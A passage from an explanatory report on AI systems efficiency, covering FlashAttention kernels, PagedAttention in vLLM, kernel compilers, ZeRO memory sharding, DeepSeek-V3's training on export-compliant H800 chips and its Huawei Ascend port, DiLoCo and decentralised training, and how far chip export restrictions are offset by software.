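| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days |

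The same method made training 15% faster or 3.5 times as fast, depending on what it replaced. Part of the difference comes from text length, since BERT's texts were half as long as GPT-2's, but much of it reflects the skill of whoever wrote the earlier code. A company that employs good kernel engineers gains far less from a publication like this than a university group using a popular library. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts the gain over standard PyTorch attention at two to three times.

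Developers can also use the saving to train better models. Training GPT-2 small on texts of 4,096 tokens took 3.6 days with FlashAttention, less time than with Megatron-LM on texts a quarter as long. The model trained on the longer texts also predicted text better.

Each new generation of chips has needed a new version of the kernel. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) was for Hopper, the generation of the H100, and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) rewrote the method for Blackwell in *FlashAttention-4*. A Blackwell B200 does 2.25 times as much 16-bit matrix arithmetic per second as an H100, but its circuits for computing exponentials are no faster. In one clock cycle, each of its processors can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each, each job takes 1,024 cycles, so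 a kernel that did one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time.

Zadouri and colleagues therefore process two tiles at once, so that the chip multiplies matrices for one while it computes exponentials for the other. They also approximate some of the exponentials with a polynomial, which runs on general-purpose arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. Finally, they skip the correction factor in the running softmax unless the largest score has risen a lot. The kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as the then-current version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network kernels.

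The remaining gains on this chip are small, because at 71% utilisation even a perfect kernel using the same number format would be only 1.4 times as fast. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from Meta and Colfax Research, reports a further average gain of 7.3% across 24 test cases, with a slight loss in the forward pass when each token can use only the tokens before it. The next large gain will probably come when a new chip changes the balance between its parts again.

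### Paging the memory of a conversation

Large batches make it cheaper to answer users, but memory limits how many conversations fit in a batch. The server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

This cache takes up a lot of memory. For each token, OPT-13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, stores two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of its 40 layers, at 2 bytes per number. That is about 0.8 MB per token, or 1.7 GB for a full-length conversation of 2,048 tokens. On an A100 with 40 GB, the parameters take up 26 GB and about 12 GB is left for the cache, enough for seven such conversations.

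A server can't know in advance how long a reply will be, so earlier systems reserved one unbroken stretch of cache memory for the longest possible conversation. Most conversations are shorter, and a 200-token exchange could take up space for 2,048 tokens. Kwon, Li and colleagues found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) that only 20% to 38% of the cache in such systems held token data.

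Operating systems have used paging to handle the same problem since the 1960s. They divide memory into equal-sized pages and give each program whichever pages are free. A table records where each page is, so the program can treat scattered pages as one continuous memory. PagedAttention applies this to the KV cache, using blocks that each hold 16 tokens by default.

If each block holds four tokens, a prompt of seven tokens needs two blocks. The server might put the first four tokens in block 7 of the chip's memory and the other three in block 1. The first token of the reply fills the last slot in block 1. For the second token, the server takes any free block, such as block 3, and adds it to the table. The attention kernel uses the table to find the keys and values in the right order. When the conversation ends, its blocks become free for other conversations. A conversation wastes at most part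 of its last block, which is up to 15 slots at the default block size of 16.

Paging also lets conversations share memory. If a user asks for several answers to one prompt, the tables for all the answers can point to the same blocks, and the server copies a block only when one answer has to change it. In tests with short instructions, sharing saved 6% to 10% of the cache. It saved 38% to 55% with beam search, a method often used in translation that develops several candidate sentences with much of the same text.

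The table lookups make the attention kernel 20% to 26% slower than NVIDIA's highly tuned one. Kwon and colleagues accepted the slowdown because attention is only one part of the work and larger batches speed up the rest.

They built PagedAttention into a free serving program called vLLM and tested it on rented A100s with models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. Request lengths came from two datasets, one of conversations shared by ChatGPT users and one of short instructions. Requests arrived at random times, and the team raised the rate to see how many the server could handle before waiting times rose sharply.

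The most relevant competitor was Orca, a research system that could already add or remove requests in a batch after every token. Its code wasn't public, so the vLLM team wrote their own version in three variants. One variant was given the length of every reply in advance, which is impossible in practice. On the shared conversations, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests as that variant, and 2.7 to 8 times as many as the one that always reserved memory for the longest possible reply. Overall, the team reports a gain of two to four times, which would cut the hardware cost of each answer by half to three quarters.

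A reimplementation of a competing system may be slower than the original, so these figures deserve some caution, although the variant with perfect foresight makes the comparison fairly demanding. The paper's largest figure, 22 times the request rate of NVIDIA's FasterTransformer, is weaker evidence for the benefit of paging, because FasterTransformer had no scheduler and the team added a simple one.

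The gain depends on memory being scarce. When the team served the 175-billion-parameter model on eight chips with plenty of spare memory and sent it short requests, the advantage over two of the Orca variants shrank. Paging does little for training, where the size of every array is known beforehand and memory can be planned accordingly.

Kernel developers have since added paging as an option in attention kernels. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper about coding agents that write kernels, presents a Blackwell kernel that handles paged caches as well as other layouts.

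### Compilers and kernel languages

Dao and colleagues listed the need to write FlashAttention in CUDA as one of its limitations. Every new variant of attention needed its own kernel, which took considerable engineering effort to write and might not work on another type of chip. Compilers can produce fast kernels without engineers having to write each one by hand.

One simple technique is fusion, which combines several kernels into one. Suppose a program has to multiply a million 16-bit numbers by a constant, add another constant and replace any negative results with zero. If each step is a separate kernel, each reads 2 MB from memory and writes 2 MB back, so the three together move 12 MB. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, so it moves 4 MB.

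*TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) gave a compiler general rules for which steps it can fuse. Steps that treat each number separately can always fuse with one another. They can also fuse with a sum that comes after them, or with a convolution (the main operation in many image networks) that comes before them. A sort can't fuse with anything. On an NVIDIA graphics card, fusion made the tested workloads 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

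Without a compiler, somebody has to write a kernel by hand for each fused combination of operations. Ten common combinations in four number formats on five types of chip would already need 200 kernels, and researchers keep inventing new operations.

TVM also tunes kernels automatically. The programmer defines each number in the result but leaves open the order of the work. The same matrix multiplication can run at very different speeds depending on the tile sizes, the loop order and how the work is divided between threads. Timing every version would take too long, so TVM trains a small statistical model to predict which ones will be fast, runs the promising ones on the real chip, and uses the measured times to improve the predictions. TVM took the idea of separating what to compute from how to compute it from Halide, a language for image processing, so this is another case of graphics research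 spilling over into AI.

Chen and colleagues tested the TVM compiler on a server GPU, an embedded GPU, an embedded CPU and an experimental accelerator. Models compiled with TVM ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as they did in existing frameworks that relied on hand-tuned libraries. Users could import and compile a model with only a few lines of code.

Several later tools divide up this work differently. Google's XLA compiles whole models for TPUs and GPUs. MLIR is a shared set of parts for building compilers, so the maker of a new chip doesn't have to start from scratch. In Triton, a language from 2019, programmers write Python-like code that works on tiles of data, and the compiler manages the individual threads and much of the fast memory. PyTorch 2 can generate Triton kernels from an ordinary PyTorch model, so its users get fused kernels without learning Triton. *CAKE* (2026), which combines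 compilers with coding agents, cites Helion, a 2025 language from the PyTorch team that is meant to make fast kernels portable. Developers use a similar language, TileLang, on Huawei's chips.

Code written with more convenient tools has run more slowly. FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version of attention on the B200. Stashuk and colleagues then wrote a kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton, that was faster on average than FlashAttention-4. But they are specialists who know in detail how Blackwell chips move data, and a beginner using TLX would still need that knowledge.

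### Machine cost and skill

Systems research can reduce the chip-hours a job takes or the skill it demands. People often call both "efficiency", but either can change without the other. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python, which compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as the usual C++ approach. This doesn't make the finished kernel run faster, but it helps researchers who aren't experts in advanced C++ try new variants of attention. By contrast, when NVIDIA speeds up a kernel inside cuDNN, users need fewer chip-hours but the same skills as before.

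The cost of skilled tuning is largely fixed, so tuning is more worthwhile for large training runs. Suppose an engineer could cut the cost of any run by 10% with three months of work, for which she is paid $100,000. She would save $140,000 on the $1.4 million run in the earlier example, so she would be worth hiring. On a $20,000 run she would save only $2,000, so she would not be. A free compiler that made the same 10% cut would save the large developer more money, but the large developer could have made that cut anyway by hiring the engineer, while for the small developer hiring her would have cost more than it saved.

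vLLM reduces both costs. Its users get larger batches without knowing anything about paging or scheduling, and its interface follows the one OpenAI offers its customers, so a programmer who has used OpenAI's service already knows most of what she needs. This matters for the worry about misuse, since a malicious group may lack money, engineers or both. None of these tools, however, tells a developer what data to collect or how to design a training run.

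### Splitting the training state

A model takes up far more memory during training than when answering users. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter under the usual training method. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its gradients, at 4 bytes each. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB before it has processed any text, but the V100 chips the team used had 32 GB each.

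The easiest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model, works on its own share of the examples, and then averages its gradients with those of the other chips. With 64 chips there are 64 copies of the training state, so adding chips doesn't make room for a larger model.

ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) assigns each chip one part of the state. With 64 chips, each one updates a sixty-fourth of the parameters, so it needs only that fraction of the optimiser's data. It also needs gradients only for its own parameters and can discard the others after sending them to the chips responsible for them. In ZeRO's last stage, each chip permanently stores only its own parameters and fetches the rest from the other chips, layer by layer, as the computation reaches them.

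| What the 64 chips split between them | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory per chip for 7.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB |
| Optimiser data | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser data, gradients and parameters | 16/64 | 1.9 GB |

ZeRO's first two stages need no extra communication. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips sum the gradients piece by piece and then send every chip the complete result, so each chip moves about two numbers per parameter. With ZeRO, each chip receives the summed gradients for its own piece, updates those parameters and sends them out instead, which moves the same amount. Splitting the parameters as well raises the traffic by half, because the chips have to exchange parameters once during the forward pass and again during the backward pass.

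Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated the 1.9 GB figure rather than measuring it, as they tested only the first two stages. The figure also leaves out the memory needed for the intermediate results of each layer. This extra memory use reduces the size of model that fits. When they split the optimiser data over 64 chips, the largest model that fitted had 6.2 billion parameters, rather than the 7.6 billion they had calculated.

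The main alternative was model parallelism, which divides the arithmetic inside each layer among the chips. It works well within one server, where the chips have fast links, but badly between servers. When the team used NVIDIA's Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, utilisation fell below 5%. On 400 V100s, ZeRO combined with model parallelism inside each server kept utilisation above 30% on average for models of 8 to 100 billion parameters. It ran up to ten times as fast as Megatron-LM alone and could handle a 170-billion-parameter model.

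ZeRO also reduced the skill needed to train large models. Model parallelism often requires developers to rewrite their models, but with ZeRO they only have to wrap them in a few lines of code. Without model parallelism, the team could train a model with up to 13 billion parameters using ZeRO, compared with 1.4 billion before. No published model was that large when the team began.

ZeRO cannot reduce the number of operations. The team calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 V100s, but training it would take at least 140 days and probably more than a year. A small group that can now fit a large model on its chips may still be unable to afford to train it. PyTorch has since added its own version, fully sharded data parallel, which splits all three parts of the state.

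### Who uses these tools, and who already had them?

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from the tools' own developers. Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that several major companies, which they did not name, were using TVM in production. Microsoft, whose researchers developed ZeRO, used it to train Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model. Turing-NLG was the largest published language model in May 2020, seven months after the ZeRO paper first appeared. *FlashAttention-3* thanks an engineer for building FlashAttention into PyTorch, so by 2024 many developers could use it without installing anything extra.

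The best-documented case of rapid spread is FlashAttention-4. In a blog post of the same name, its developers say that they worked with NVIDIA to put some of their techniques into cuDNN. About eight months after they first released their code, the latest cuDNN was roughly as fast as their kernel. Anyone whose software calls cuDNN for attention could then get most of the benefit by updating it, perhaps without hearing of the research.

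NVIDIA also had some of these methods before the academics published them. Dao and colleagues started from fused attention code that NVIDIA had already made public, which helps explain why they beat NVIDIA's BERT record by only 15%. Before ZeRO's release, NVIDIA had used model parallelism to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and Google had used it to train one with 11 billion, so ZeRO gave others an easier way to train models of that size.

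NVIDIA's own attention kernels also compare better with public ones on its newer chips. *Ask, Don't Equip* ranks existing attention kernels in a range of settings, and NVIDIA's cuDNN was the fastest in 54 of 182 settings on Hopper and 92 of 124 on the newer Blackwell. By then cuDNN contained techniques from FlashAttention-4, so its lead on Blackwell doesn't show that NVIDIA could have managed without the published work.

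It is harder to tell what the leading AI laboratories had in private. They seldom publish the kernels they use for their largest models, and a company that spends billions of dollars on chips has good reason to pursue a gain of even 1%. But Meta and xAI contributed computing time to FlashAttention-4, and some of its developers worked at Meta. When Stashuk and his colleagues set out to write a faster kernel a few months later, they modeled it on FlashAttention-4 and compared its performance with that kernel's. Meta is unlikely to have supported a public kernel if it already had a much better one. Most likely, the leading laboratories had parts of these methods and could have worked out the rest, though doing so would have taken some months of scarce engineers' time. Smaller developers would have had to wait until someone released the code.

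## How far can software make up for restricted, older or scattered chips?

Software can't raise a chip's peak rate, so a developer whose chips run at 40% utilisation could get at most 2.5 times as much computation from them. Going further would require fewer operations, lower-precision numbers or more chips. This limit matters most to developers who can't buy the best chips or can't put enough of them in one place. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the best-documented case because it has published its models and much of its training software.

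### Training on a chip with slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. NVIDIA cut the bandwidth between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 billion bytes a second, counting both directions (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). It also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use, but did not change the speed of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

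V3 depends heavily on these links because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

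DeepSeek spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token has to be sent to its experts and the results sent back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that this communication would take about as long as the computing, so chips that did one after the other would sit idle about half the time.

The engineers first reduced the traffic. Within a server, a chip can send about 160 billion bytes a second in practice, but its connection to other servers carries only about 40 billion. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the token would cross this slower network eight times. V3's router therefore chooses servers before experts. It scores every expert for the token, adds up the two highest scores in each server and keeps the four servers with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts in those four servers. The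 token crosses the slow network at most four times, and the faster links inside each server carry it to the right chips.

This rule sometimes keeps a token from reaching an expert that the router would otherwise have picked. DeepSeek later dropped the limit on servers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company redesigned how it split up the work so that training stayed efficient without the limit.

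They then arranged for most of the remaining traffic to move while the chips were doing arithmetic. They divided V3's layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line, and fed small batches of text in from both ends so that a chip could compute on one batch while another batch's data was travelling. The method, called DualPipe, needs two copies of the parameters in memory. It also reserves up to 20 of each chip's processors for communication, which leaves fewer for arithmetic.

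Shorter numbers helped with both problems. V3 did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers, and it sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, which halved that traffic. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, as in NVIDIA's later 4-bit format.

When the H800 adds up 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in a test with 4,096 products per sum the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the total to more precise general-purpose units after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's loss.

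With all this in place, V3's training reached 39% or 44% utilisation, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in attention. Zhao and colleagues measured this against the chip's 16-bit peak, so the share of its 8-bit peak is lower. Both figures are still respectable for any chip, and they suggest that software made up for most of the slowdown that the slower links would have caused in training. This was possible because NVIDIA had left the chip's arithmetic units intact, and no kernel could have made up for missing ones.

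Software has done less to speed up answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending a batch of tokens to their experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer over DeepSeek's network. Two batches take turns, so each token needs 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers. This limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second for the links in an NVIDIA GB200 rack, which carry 900 billion bytes a second in each direction. Both figures are theoretical limits, but the 18-fold difference comes entirely from the links.

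V3's design also suits cheap hardware. It compresses the KV cache to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for the large Llama model. Zhao and colleagues report that people have run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server with a consumer graphics card, costing about $10,000 altogether. That speed is enough for one person to use the model, but such a server would not help anyone train a similar one.

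### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.664 million of these for the main stage, which covered 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $5.576 million.

The figure is consistent with the company's other numbers, so there is little reason to doubt the cost of the run itself. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens take 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Dividing this by the 9.6 billion chip-seconds of the main run gives 386 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured.

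DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which can be expensive. One 8-bit trial trained a model similar to V3's predecessor on about a trillion tokens, at about 155 billion operations per token. That is 4% of the arithmetic in V3's main run, and the team needed a second run at 16 bits for comparison. The figure also leaves out salaries and data, and presumably the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose skills the team transferred to V3 during post-training.

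Another developer would pay roughly $5.6 million to repeat DeepSeek's run if it already had the recipe, the data and a working cluster. Finding the recipe cost more, but DeepSeek then published most of it. DeepSeek also released two libraries that developers with unrestricted H100s can use, DeepGEMM for 8-bit matrix multiplication and DeepEP for moving tokens between experts.

Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic. A model that used as many operations per token as the large Llama would have needed about 26 million chip-hours, or $52 million, at the same utilisation and with the same number of tokens. Hiding the communication saved at most a factor of two, since the chips would otherwise have spent half their time waiting. But the two savings depend on each other, because a mixture of experts is much less attractive on slow links without software to hide the traffic.

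### Moving to another maker's chips

A developer who can't get NVIDIA chips may be able to buy another company's, but then she has to move her software to them. Suppose her training program calls a matrix library in 200 places. If the new chip's library uses different function names, input order or data layout, she has to edit and retest all 200 calls. If it accepts the same calls, she can replace the old library with it and leave her own code mostly unchanged. Specialists still have to rewrite the inside of the library for the new chip, but they do it once for all its users.

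On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released open-source programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices at 16, 8 and 4 bits and keeps the programming interface of the NVIDIA version, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepEP-Ascend routes tokens to experts and combines the results. The two companies also tuned the software for a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips.

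Matching libraries don't help with kernels that developers have written themselves. For those, the release added native Ascend 950 support to TileLang, a language in which programmers work on whole tiles of data, as they do in Triton. *TileLang* (2025) describes how the language separates the flow of data from the scheduling of the work, as the TVM compiler does. This separation makes it easier to keep a kernel's description and change the chip-specific part.

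TileLang's compiler translates programs into TVM's internal format and reuses TVM's tools, so Chen and colleagues' work on TVM now also helps developers program Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek claims that the port to Huawei's Ascend chips is nearly complete. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) quotes the company as saying that TileLang supplied most of the kernels for training its V4 models, and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. The new matrix library reached 99.8% of the chip's theoretical 16-bit peak under some conditions, according to *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (Mynavi News, 2026).

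The company took these measurements itself, on a proof-of-concept hardware kit that the public can't obtain, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat them. It is also easiest to approach a chip's peak speed on a large matrix multiplication. V3's training ran at around 40% of peak, even though DeepSeek had excellent matrix kernels, because training a whole model also involves moving data and waiting for other chips.

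The software also runs on only a few kinds of hardware. DeepGEMM-Ascend needs Ascend 950 series chips and a specific version of CANN, Huawei's basic software for its chips. DeepEP-Ascend needs both of these and a particular kind of link between the chips. Owners of older Ascend chips therefore gain little from these two libraries.

Few developers had shown interest in the Ascend libraries when TechRadar checked. On GitHub, where DeepSeek publishes its code, DeepGEMM-Ascend had 515 stars, against 8,522 for the NVIDIA version. DeepEP-Ascend had 224, against more than 10,200 for the original. The comparison favors the NVIDIA versions because they had been public for over a year, and stars measure curiosity better than use. Huawei also has a poor reputation among developers. TechRadar cites a Huawei researcher who said that CANN made Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use, and an Epoch AI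 report that Huawei sends engineers to large customers to help move their training code from CUDA.

Shan and Patel take a more favourable view in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (21 October 2026). They tested an Ascend 950PR and call Huawei's software mature. They also found a hardware problem that better software can't solve. Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so the company sells many versions of the chip with different core counts and memory sizes. This probably makes tuning harder, because the best tile size on one version may be wrong for another.

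Huawei told reporters that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. This is more persuasive than a benchmark, since a training run tests the whole system for weeks, but it is unclear how large that part was. Matching interfaces have made Ascend chips easier for DeepSeek to use, but they don't increase the number that Huawei can make.

### Training over ordinary networks

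Some developers have enough chips, but they are spread across several sites with slow connections between them. With ordinary data parallelism, the chips have to average their gradients after every step. A model with 10 billion parameters has 20 GB of gradients at 2 bytes each. A link that carries 3 trillion bytes per second, as in a rack of Rubin chips, can move them in 7 milliseconds. A 1 gigabit per second internet connection takes 160 seconds. If the computing for each step takes ten seconds, the chips work only 6% of the time.

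Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging results far less often. They worked at Google DeepMind and adapted a method from federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Each worker, which can be a whole cluster, starts with a copy of the model and its own share of the text. It trains for 500 steps in the usual way without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and all the workers average their differences:

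Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Here k is the number of workers, θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θᵢ stands for worker i's parameters at the end. A second optimiser then treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared parameters, using Nesterov momentum to carry some of the movement from earlier rounds into the new one. Every worker receives the updated parameters, and the next round begins.

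For example, suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers finish the round with 0.90 and 0.96. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so plain averaging would set the shared parameter to 0.93. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, momentum could lower it further. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, plain averaging gave clearly worse models.

For the model with 10 billion parameters, the workers now exchange 20 GB every 500 steps, an average of 40 MB per step. They wait 160 seconds after 5,000 seconds of computing, so they work 97% of the time. (This counts one transfer in one direction. A real exchange also has to send the updated parameters back.)

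In the main experiment, the team trained a model with 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps, then with DiLoCo for 128 rounds of 500 steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Method | Computing used | Time taken | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, ordinary data parallelism | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
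| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. This comparison may overstate DiLoCo's advantage, because the team tuned its second optimiser but left the other training settings unchanged, even for the comparison run with batches eight times as large. The more useful finding is that perplexity rose by only 2.9% when the workers exchanged results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

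Adding workers soon made little difference. Going from eight workers to 64, each doing the same number of steps, used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, so they gave little indication of what would happen at the scale of a modern language model. Researchers have since developed the method further. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) transfers data while computing continues, much as DeepSeek does inside one cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such runs more resilient.

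DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem, because every worker has to hold the whole model. At the 16 bytes per parameter that Rajbhandari and colleagues counted, training a model with 10 billion parameters takes 160 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card has. That rules out volunteers with one card each, though a company with several small clusters can still train a model this size.

*Agora* (2026) describes a way to include such volunteers by giving each participant only one section of the model and compressing the traffic between sections. In a run that anyone could join, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Machines joined and left throughout. The run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the finished model was almost as good as one from a conventional run.

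*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest well-documented model from a decentralised training run, with 72 billion parameters. The run was open to anyone and used ordinary internet connections. The developers found the model broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on single clusters, and well ahead of earlier decentralised models such as INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The comparison models include a 65-billion-parameter model from LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA models, none of which is close to the current frontier.

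0G Labs (2026) claims to have set a larger record in July 2025 by training a 107-billion-parameter model over connections of 1 gigabit per second. Its evidence is weaker, because the claim comes from a press release responding to the publicity for Covenant-72B, and the company promises to publish the weights only after it has retrained the model.

These runs used far less total computing than DeepSeek-V3. By the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 140 times as many. Covenant-72B took 4.3 × 10^23 operations for each trillion tokens it processed, so it would have needed more than eight trillion tokens to match DeepSeek-V3's total.

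V3 was a fairly small training run for a leading model. Training the large Llama model of 2024 on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the largest runs have since kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, one in 2026 would take around 9 × 10^26. That is about 35,000 times the computing used for Pluralis-8B, and about 2,000 times what Covenant-72B used for each trillion tokens it processed. These estimates are rough, but the gap would still be wide if they were off by a factor of ten.

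Large companies could use the same methods to link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes this from training by volunteers, and gives the example of splitting a 10-gigawatt run into ten one-gigawatt blocks so that the company doesn't have to find all the power in one place. Epoch AI sketches such a run across a dozen sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

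Training by volunteers and training across one company's data centres raise different concerns. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a single large data centre is easy to detect and has an owner whom a government can regulate, which is less true of a crowd of volunteers. This is why some people want to restrict research on decentralised training. For now, the volunteers' models are too small to add much to what people can already do with a downloaded model. A company that links several data centres may train frontier models, but it is still large and visible.

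### Do chip restrictions provoke the research that weakens them?

US export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but mostly don't limit the published research they can read. Some critics think the limits defeat their own purpose by pushing Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Supporters reply that even an efficient developer would do better with more chips.

The critics can point to the design of V3. Zhao and colleagues attribute several design choices, including the limit on servers and the decision not to split individual layers between chips during training, directly to the H800's slower links. The work on Ascend software also has a political aim. DeepSeek described it as a step towards an independent, "self-controlled" software ecosystem, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

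But most of V3's efficiency has other origins. Researchers outside China had been building mixture-of-experts models for years, and NVIDIA's own software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it. Researchers with A100s developed FlashAttention. Google, which designs its own chips, developed DiLoCo to address the difficulty of putting thousands of devices in one building. Chips are expensive for everyone, so developers look for efficient methods with or without export rules. The restrictions probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on more than how hard they worked, but nobody can be sure without knowing what they would have built with H100s.

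There is stronger evidence that chip shortages still limit AI developers. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". More than a year later, Shan and Patel wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", which indicates that the company has not found a substitute for chips.

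If a published method doubles what a small company and a larger rival get from each chip, the ratio between them stays the same, but each additional chip becomes twice as valuable to both. DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips may help restricted chips more than others and so narrow the gap, but only the part caused by the links.

The answer changes if a government cares about a fixed level of capability rather than a lead. If a model becomes dangerous after a certain amount of useful training, doubling efficiency lets the smaller company reach that point with half the chips, however far ahead its rival is. DeepSeek's V3 suggests that chip limits may not prevent this. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to leading closed models of 2024 such as GPT-4o, and its final training run took less than two months on chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the export rules.

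Restrictions may undermine themselves more by creating demand for Chinese chips than by encouraging efficiency research. A company that can't buy NVIDIA's chips has a reason to help a domestic supplier, and DeepSeek has given Huawei software and a demanding customer. The US rules are only part of the cause, because China may also keep NVIDIA's chips out, as TechRadar notes. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. That would require Huawei to make many more good chips than it does now.

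## How much of the fall in AI costs comes from systems and hardware research?

Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Better chips and higher utilisation probably account for about half of that fall, and the rest came from needing fewer operations. Outsiders can't do the same breakdown for frontier models, because the companies that train them keep most of the necessary numbers private.

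In the cost equation, costs fall when price-performance, utilisation or algorithmic efficiency improves. Better algorithmic efficiency means needing fewer operations for the same performance. These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting how many times each one halves the cost. If chips fall to a quarter of their price for the same performance and training needs an eighth of the operations, the cost halves five times, twice from cheaper chips and three times from better algorithms.

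### Training GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

The 2019 figure is an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he calculates it as the cost of renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, at a list price of $8 an hour each. OpenAI may have paid less.

Karpathy has since reproduced GPT-2 with two free programs he wrote. In 2024, he could train the smallest version with llm.c in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) reported. The largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, cost him $672. In January 2026, his newer program, nanochat, took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour. The nanochat model is smaller than the original and was trained on different text, but it counts as matching GPT-2 because it scores higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

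nanochat's *Leaderboard* records enough detail to fill in the cost equation for 2026. The run took 10,949 seconds and 4.33 × 10^19 operations. At their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second each, eight H100s could have done twice as many in that time, so utilisation was 50%.

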